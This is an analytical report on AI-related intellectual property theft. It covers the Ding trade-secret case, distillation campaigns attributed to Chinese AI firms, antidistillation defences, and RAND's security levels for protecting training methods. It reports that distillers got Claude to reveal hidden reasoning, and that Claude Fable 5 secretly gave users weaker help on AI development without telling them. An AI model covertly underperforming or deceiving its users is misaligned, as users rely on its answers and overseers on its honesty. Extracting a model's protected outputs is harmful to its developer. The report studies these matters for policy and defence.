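Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government. Economic espionage charges can be hard to carry through even against a state-owned company. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against China's Pangang Group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

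### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026) puts the fine at $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. The US Department of Justice announced that another California engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. Gong's files concerned technology for detecting missile launches, which may explain much of the difference in their sentences.

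Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes. Prosecutors could appeal the acquittal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says they would face a demanding standard.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the department used a law signed in January 2023 against foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of US trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. (VOA's report still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months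 after the acquittal.)

The sanctions were somewhat at odds with the trial. Prosecutors had presented MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived, and the State Department was now treating conduct the judge had called "feeble" as a significant theft. However, MiraclePlus had hosted a presentation by Ding, whose slides openly proposed to replicate Google's platform.

### How much the files helped anyone

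There is no public evidence that the files helped anybody build anything. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no proof that Ding had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The closest thing to a transfer was the demonstration video, which a MiraclePlus executive watched. The FBI had Ding's devices six weeks after the conference. Besides its founder, Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. It signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute and listed prospective customers, but no evidence of a working product came out at the trial.

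Zhisuan was in no position to reproduce Google's system or to save years of work by studying the files. It is harder to judge how much they could have helped a more capable company. The prosecution's experts said they would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that someone could use the 105 documents to replicate the system or even parts of it. Both opinions could be right, because a large chip company might avoid years of dead ends by studying Google's choices and still be unable to reproduce the result from documents alone.

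Much of the know-how was also specific to Google. Before Ding started copying, a recruiter relayed one Chinese company's worry that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere. The files were limited in the same way, since a company without TPUs has little use for software that manages them. The GPU documents would have been more relevant to Rongshu, which planned to buy Nvidia chips. Having the files did not make Ding persuasive either, since he had already uploaded most of them when the three investment firms turned him down.

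### The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage

Soviet spies passed Moscow about 10,000 pages on the American atomic bomb project, fewer than Ding copied, but the Soviet Union made far better use of them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that two spies separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test. The second copy of the design reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not an American trick. Even so, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spying, so the time saved was modest, although it may have mattered strategically.

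The Soviets also learned a lot from the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project that the US government published five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the advanced technical details were what needed protecting. His critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets time, and the historian Michael Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and filled some of its gaps with stolen details. Published papers and patents could make files like Ding's more useful in the same way.

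Ding's case differs from Soviet atomic espionage in who received the secrets and what they needed to achieve. The Soviet state had a bomb programme, thousands of engineers and a leader, Stalin, who had ordered them to follow the American path closely, while Ding had a start-up and a slide deck. One working bomb design was enough to make the Soviet Union a nuclear power, but an AI company that copied Google's chips would still have to keep up with the next ones.

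The control of materials is a closer parallel. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made one type of bomb slow and expensive for the Soviets to build. The stolen plutonium design gave them a way around the shortage. The United States now restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and stolen chip designs could in principle weaken those restrictions if someone in China could manufacture the chips.

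*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also warns that spying can make a race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's lead and increasing hostility. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the leader's safety level as lead divided by enmity, so a theft that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower safety from 0.6 to 0.25. Ding's theft probably didn't change Google's lead, but hostility can rise even when a thief achieves nothing. If the lead stayed at 0.3, the same rise in enmity would lower safety to about 0.38.

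## Distillation: training rival models on the outputs of American ones

A company can distil an AI model by asking it questions and training another model on the replies, each of which reveals a little of how the original behaves. This doesn't require access to the developer's internal systems, whereas Linwei Ding needed a Google login to reach the files he stole. In 2026 Anthropic, and later the US government, accused Chinese companies of using false accounts to collect millions of replies to train competing models. Experiments leave little doubt that distillation can teach a model a lot, but it is much less clear how far it explains China's progress in AI.

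### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation needs a teacher model, whose answers the copier collects, and a student model to train on them.

1. The copier writes or gathers questions in an area where the student is weak, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the replies.
3. It discards bad replies, for example by running the teacher's code or comparing its answer with a known one.
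4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining replies.

The last step works like pretraining. The software shows the student a question and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and the student gives a probability to every token (piece of a word) that could come next. The penalty for each token is

*−log p*,

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. With natural logarithms, a student that gave it a 90% chance has a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 10% has a penalty of 2.30. The software then adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty over the whole reply.

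A student model learns very little from a bare answer. If the answer to a word problem is 18, the student has only a token or two to imitate, and many faulty methods also lead to 18. A reasoning trace for the same problem might run to 200 tokens, each showing what to do next given the work so far. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) offers some evidence that students also learn which steps matter. After a small model had trained on a larger one's traces, the two agreed more closely on which sentences of a trace deserved the most attention.

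A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts, providing rewards for reinforcement learning, or write new exercises for the student. These techniques are common, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

### What a student loses when the reasoning is hidden

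Ma and colleagues, who rewrote traces to make them bad teaching material, also trained student models on the final answers alone. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. The table gives the percentage of problems each student model solved.

| Student model | Test | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
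| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

These numbers, which make hiding the trace look like a nearly complete defence, may overstate its effect. The students were tiny by commercial standards, and training on bare answers probably taught them to answer at once and skip reasoning they might otherwise have done. A company that already has a good reasoning model would not need to train it on bare answers.

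The loss was much smaller in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), where the student learned to carry out tasks on websites. It succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning, and at 33.6% after training on the actions alone. An agent's clicks and keystrokes already record the steps it took, so there is less to gain by hiding its reasoning. That matters because most of the accused companies were reportedly targeting coding and other agent work.

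Training the student on truncated reasoning worked worse than training it on none. The researchers cut each passage of reasoning, which averaged about 1,000 characters, to 500 characters and then to 250, and the student's success rate fell to 31.0% and then 26.8%, apparently because it learned to stop in the middle of a thought. In another run they let the teacher think for longer, and the student did worse still, at 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking privately and wrote down something closer to a summary. Summaries may therefore make poor training data, although a copier that noticed this could leave them out.

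Rivals may not need a model's original reasoning to copy it. *TraceForge* (2026) kept a teacher model's questions and answers but replaced its reasoning traces with newly generated ones. In the two comparisons, the student model scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher with the new traces than with the teacher's own. The paper attributes this to the new traces presenting the material in a way more familiar to the student. If this holds up for larger models, hiding traces makes copying more laborious, but the teacher's answers may still give a well-equipped rival most of what it needs.

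### Anthropic's count

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting abilities from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

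| Company | Exchanges | Share | Abilities it targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges, about 87 times as many as DeepSeek, which is far better known. Citing the full 16 million to explain DeepSeek's success therefore greatly overstates DeepSeek's share.

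DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could still have been valuable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* describes training student models with up to 32 billion weights on public collections of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples, both smaller than DeepSeek's set. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and had used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek generated some 800,000 training examples with its own models when it made R1.

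MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude may overstate how much copying took place. A coding agent can exchange dozens of messages with a model over a single task, and some of the traffic may have come from engineers who wanted Claude's help with their work. That would also break Anthropic's rules and save MiniMax time, but it would not put Claude's abilities into a MiniMax model. The strongest sign of deliberate copying is that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

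Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and argued in the same post that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

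In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, attributing 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, at an average of about 640,000 a day. The minimum figures for the four companies add up to roughly 45 million exchanges, of which Alibaba's share is 64%. SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

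### The joint advisory

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which formally accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

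That is a much stronger claim than that the companies did it, and the part of the advisory about DeepSeek doesn't support it well. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were out by then, and perhaps also a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The original R1 can't have been trained on the outputs of any of these later models, and the last three came out after mid-2025 by any reasonable definition.

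More charitably, the agencies may have grouped several campaigns under two familiar names and put the wrong end date on them. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released new versions of V3 later that year. The accusation could then be true of DeepSeek's later models. But it would do little to explain how the first R1 arrived four months after o1, which is what most needs explaining.

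The entry on Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited, but OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it requires no false account. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model that turned up in the evidence, without separating wrongful copying from ordinary use.

The agencies' claim about cost is better supported. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the computing for the final training run, so it would understate the full cost even if DeepSeek had made all of its data honestly.

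### What the accused companies and other critics reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competitors, which weakens the spokesperson's point about US firms.

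DeepSeek had addressed the charge a year earlier, in material published with the journal version of its R1 paper. It acknowledged that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them on purpose. Such accidental distillation is almost impossible to avoid now that so much online text comes from chatbots. It also makes traces of an American model in a Chinese one hard to interpret.

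The sharpest exchange concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights released in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5 to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The agencies repeated the allegation in September. Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, attributed the gains to an original architecture (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3 Is a Hit and Moonshot Responds to the Controversy*). Moonshot said K3 was about two and a half times as efficient as its previous model, K2.

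*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July and congratulated the company on training a frontier model in 15 days. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) had reported that Fable 5's general release was on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's. That is still far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but it could be enough time to collect Fable's answers and use them in a last round of training. The two sides could both be partly right if Moonshot designed and pretrained K3 itself and then used Fable's answers to improve it at the end.

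Some of the doubt comes from people with no reason to flatter Moonshot. Li reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights but conceded in the same post that distillation could not account for the model's performance. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to punish companies that use mass fraud to gain access, but thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot itself for its work on groups of agents. He thinks stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

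R1-Zero is good evidence for this view, since it improved without a teacher. The history of the gap between the countries fits it fairly well too. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. On that index the best Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9 points, even though the advisory dates much of the distillation to that year. It then narrowed to 5 points with Kimi K3. If distillation were the main force behind Chinese models, the gap should have kept shrinking as the campaigns grew. (It might have grown even more without them, and SCSP itself cautions that test scores can't separate home-grown progress from copying.)

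Measuring how much distillation helped would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the distilled data and one without. Researchers can do this with small student models, but only the accused companies could do it for K3 or MiniMax's models, and they have little reason to publish the result. On present evidence, distillation probably saved these companies months on particular skills, such as coding with tools, but they probably did most of the work behind their models themselves.

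Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Several of the researchers quoted by Shen objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect how much the student models gained.

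### Hidden traces and the developers who need them

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers as an encrypted block, which they can't read but send back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier thinking. Distillers had found a way to make Claude print the hidden text. Anthropic responded with a new rule, which it explains in *Preserved thinking*. The service now accepts an encrypted block only if the earlier part of the conversation is unchanged, and on several models only the account that created a block can use it. The rule covers every developer using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models.

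Honest developers also edit earlier messages to shorten long conversations and save money, insert reminders, or change an agent's tools halfway through a task. They now have to rebuild these features in ways that Anthropic supports, or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can make it use many more tokens. The rule also has some benefits for them, including lower costs when the service can reuse earlier work and less risk of exposing private information in a shared transcript.

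Hiding the reasoning traces also makes it harder for users to find out why an answer went wrong. Outside researchers can no longer use the traces to check whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour, though the developer still can.

### Altered replies

A developer can instead keep the traces visible but make them worse for training. Antidistillation sampling does this by changing the probabilities the teacher uses to pick each token, favouring tokens that look plausible but would mislead a student. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example with obvious side effects, in which a model switches languages in the middle of an English maths problem and writes malformed fragments, even though its final answer is correct. The researchers propose a method that produces cleaner traces.

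Such defences also look stronger in simple tests than they are. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student model that adapted to the defence scored up to 11.9 percentage points higher than one that did not adapt. The researchers want developers to judge a defence by how readable the traces remain and how much they cost to produce, as well as by how badly a student learns from them.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their advisory that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. The change has to be subtle because a copier who notices it will discard the reply. But an honest customer flagged by mistake won't notice it either, and may rely on a deliberately worse answer.

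Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier, with bad results. According to Goldman, the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give users weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling them. Other restrictions visibly switched users to an older model. Anthropic defended the hidden restriction as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

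That is a small share, but it could consist mostly of innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests come from copiers, and that a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.02% of everyone else's. It would flag about 290 requests, close to 0.03% of the total, and about 200 of those would come from honest users. When wrongdoers are a tiny minority, it is hard to keep false flags from outnumbering correct ones.

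Researchers protested within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. The company apologised the next day and promised to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the filters. According to WinBuzzer (2026), requests suspected of distillation would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8.

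Visible restrictions still hindered independent testers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who overlooked the log would have published a score that came partly from Opus. Testers who connected to Fable directly got refusals instead, unless they chose to let Opus answer.

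### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies can also tell each other about suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and the three agencies recommend that everyone do so. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October 2026 proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write such guidance.

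Sharing signs of coordinated copying among companies resembles the confidential channel in Haotian Ding's model of safety warnings, since only the defenders learn from it. It harms ordinary users less than altered replies do, as long as the companies don't share customers' conversations. But one company's false alarm could lead several others to cut off the same customer. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had often exploited, so some people who depend on cheap access now face more obstacles.

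Public accounts of distillation are themselves an information hazard. Anthropic's February post included an example of the prompts it had seen and outlined how it had recognised the campaigns, and the accused companies could read both. Developers unsure whether distilling Claude was worth the effort also learned that three competitors thought it was. But cloud providers and other AI companies learned what to look for, and the public got figures to debate.

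### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the State Department would have to assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of those entities. The government could then impose financial sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.

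The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop AI safely. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

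Critics object mainly to how the bill defines the offence. Ho (2026), in *US Bill Against AI Model Theft Raises Fears for Innovation*, reports concerns that the definition relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can rewrite at any time. A researcher who broke one of those terms could face federal sanctions. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, so that an AI developer's accusation alone isn't enough to put it there. That demand is reasonable given the errors in the September advisory.

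Fedasiuk argues that Washington already has the legal powers it needs to punish large-scale fraud. The most obvious is the Entity List, but as of mid-October the government had put no company on it over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

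## RAND's framework for protecting research methods

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND set out what it would take to keep training methods and other algorithmic insights secret. Their framework has five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable thief than the one before. They leave it to each company to decide which insights are worth protecting.

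### Why insights leak more easily than weights

Under the RAND team's definition, an algorithmic insight may apply before, during or after training, or when people use the finished model. The definition leaves out model weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

One of RAND's examples is Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 discovery about how to use a fixed amount of computing power. Developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and could get better results from a smaller model and more text. Another example is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so the answer appears sooner.

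Each of these ideas fits into a sentence or two, so someone could mention it at a party or write it on a whiteboard in view of a window. Engineers have to know about a method to use it, whereas nobody can memorise billions of weights. Complicated insights, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to leak. But some of the most valuable insights are short, such as the transformer's attention mechanism, which could leak through one overheard phone call.

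Spying techniques that would be nearly useless for stealing weights therefore become serious threats. In 2014, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, as they vibrated with the sound.

### How thieves could get them

The RAND team started from the threats in an earlier RAND report on model weights, reviewed the literature and consulted 20 experts. Ten of the experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. They judged which attacks different kinds of adversary could carry out and how well various defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of answers in a gap analysis to find levels where the defences looked too weak or stronger than necessary.

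The ratings are informed opinions, not counts of real thefts. Most of the experts worked in security, and the team lists only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. The group therefore knew more about preventing theft than about how the precautions would affect a research team.

The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting hold of an insight, in nine categories.

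| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 |
| Stealing or misusing login details | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
| Persuading, pressuring or planting people | 7 |
| Reaching data or networks, including by surveillance | 9 |
| Physical access to systems | 9 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 4 |

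Thirty-eight of these also threaten model weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching staff, listening to them or getting them to talk.

The experts rated several ways of getting information through people as feasible for every class of adversary, even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. These attacks need little technical skill because they rely on mistakes by the company and its staff. An employee might fall for a fake message, leave a password exposed or describe a project to a friendly stranger at a conference. Former employees take what they know with them, and may not realise that their old employer considers it secret. AI researchers are also used to discussing their work openly, and software can't stop them from doing so in person.

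A feasible attempt may still be unlikely to succeed. For example, an amateur can easily start a conversation with a researcher but may not know which part of the answer is valuable.

### The five security levels

The levels are cumulative, so a company at Level 3 also has everything in Levels 1 and 2. The table gives the largest operation that each level should usually stop.

| Level | Adversary | Main measures | Cost to researchers |
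|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Login with more than a password, encryption, software that detects intruders | Very little |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Small, though open discussion shrinks |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, limits on copying and screenshots, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Slower collaboration and less freedom in how to work |
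| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Networks cut off from the internet, two people to open the most sensitive material, shielded rooms | Searches on leaving, remote work only from approved places, rules on travel and reporting relationships |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's support | Separate hardened buildings, security clearance, one top compartment per person | No remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

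Level 5 comes with a weaker assurance than the other levels, namely that someone could plausibly claim it would stop most such operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier developers may already meet Levels 1 and 2, and compare Level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Level 3's limits on copying would have hindered Linwei Ding, who pasted Google's documents into a notes app.

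Levels 4 and 5 would change working conditions at an AI company. At Level 4, staff would need approval for publications and have to follow rules on social media. At Level 5, only people with one country's security clearance could see the protected insights, and the company could not routinely share them with foreign nationals. A company that recruits internationally would have to keep some researchers away from its best methods or lose those researchers. The buildings and clearance procedures could also take years to set up, so a company would have to start paying for them before it knew whether it needed them.

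The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels. At higher levels, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against a state. The measures that would hurt productivity were the most controversial, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and the measures were expensive. The framework can't settle the disagreement because the team did not estimate what any insight was worth or how much each level would slow research.

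### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. A thief who gets into one group therefore learns only part of what the company knows, and few employees know enough to give away the rest.

The RAND team illustrates this with an invented company that has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop. At Level 1, she finds it in an internal library, where a thief with any employee's password could also find it.

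At Level 2, Dr Chen's manager asks the training team, whose leader sends a summary of the relevant part of the recipe. At Level 3, each team's secrets form a compartment with its own codeword and confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary, and the computer system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams' compartments have never exchanged anything before. At Level 4, two people approve the request, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the summary carries a marker that would identify Dr Chen as the source if it leaked. At Level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who can't see technical material pass on her question, and the answer arrives on a removable drive controlled by two people.

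Dr Chen gets an answer at every level, but from Level 2 onwards the answer covers only the question she asked. If she had read the whole recipe, she might have noticed that a different kind of data would improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that restricting people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, where a project often combines ideas from several areas.

AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code might suggest a secret technique to a programmer who isn't cleared to see it. Level 4 therefore bans assistants that run on outside computers, and even an internal one would need its own restrictions.

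### What a leak is worth in computing power

The rate at which better methods cut the computing power needed for a fixed result, a halving about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, gives a rough value for a leak. If a company has kept *m* months of this progress to itself, a rival that obtains all of it can reach the same result with less computing power, by a factor of

*2^(m/8)*.

Sixteen months of secret insights would halve the rival's training costs twice, to a quarter of what they were. A training run that would have cost $100 million would cost $25 million. The rival could also spend the full $100 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $400 million.

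Nobody outside the companies knows the value of *m*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If secret methods explained the whole average gap, they would be worth a factor of 1.8. They probably explain only part of it, since American companies also have more chips.

A thief may also get only some of the secrets. If a company split methods that together give a fourfold gain into four equally valuable compartments, and the gains from each multiplied, one compartment would give a gain of only about 1.4 times.

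The eight-month figure is old for this field, and newer estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is only 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate, based on how quickly later models match an earlier one's abilities with less computing power.

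In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is ten times a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Time to halve the computing power | Value of 16 secret months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months | 1.9× |
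| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 4× |
| Prices of open models | 3× | 7.6 months | 4.3× |
| All training, Ho's best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 22× |
| Catching up with earlier models | 60× | 2 months | 235× |

The figure of 235 is a poor guide to the value of a theft. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the 60× article, a reader objected that models such as Grok 3 drive the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match their performance with less. Ho's figure needs adjusting too, because he thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, and a thief who stole a method for cleaning data would still need data to use it on. A figure closer to the lower ones seems more reasonable for a theft of methods alone.

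### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these calculations assume that a method is worth the same to a small company as to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that this assumption may be badly wrong.

Researchers took a small modern language model, reversed improvements from the past decade one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, a type of model common before the transformer, all the tested improvements together gave a reduction of 7.9 times. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them evidently overlapped. Earlier researchers had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, so most of the progress remained unexplained.

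Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of model at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Epoch AI reads their results as a gain of 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers take about 10²² calculations as the scale of notable models in 2023. Extending the trend to that scale gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ calculations, a tiny amount by today's standards, the total might be only 20 times, or 1.3 times a year. At these rates, sixteen months of secrets would be worth a factor of 2.7 at 10²² calculations and 1.4 at 10¹⁶.

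These figures are shaky because they extrapolate from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large. The experiments also didn't cover better data or reinforcement learning. But if the general pattern holds, a stolen method is most useful to a thief who already has a lot of chips.

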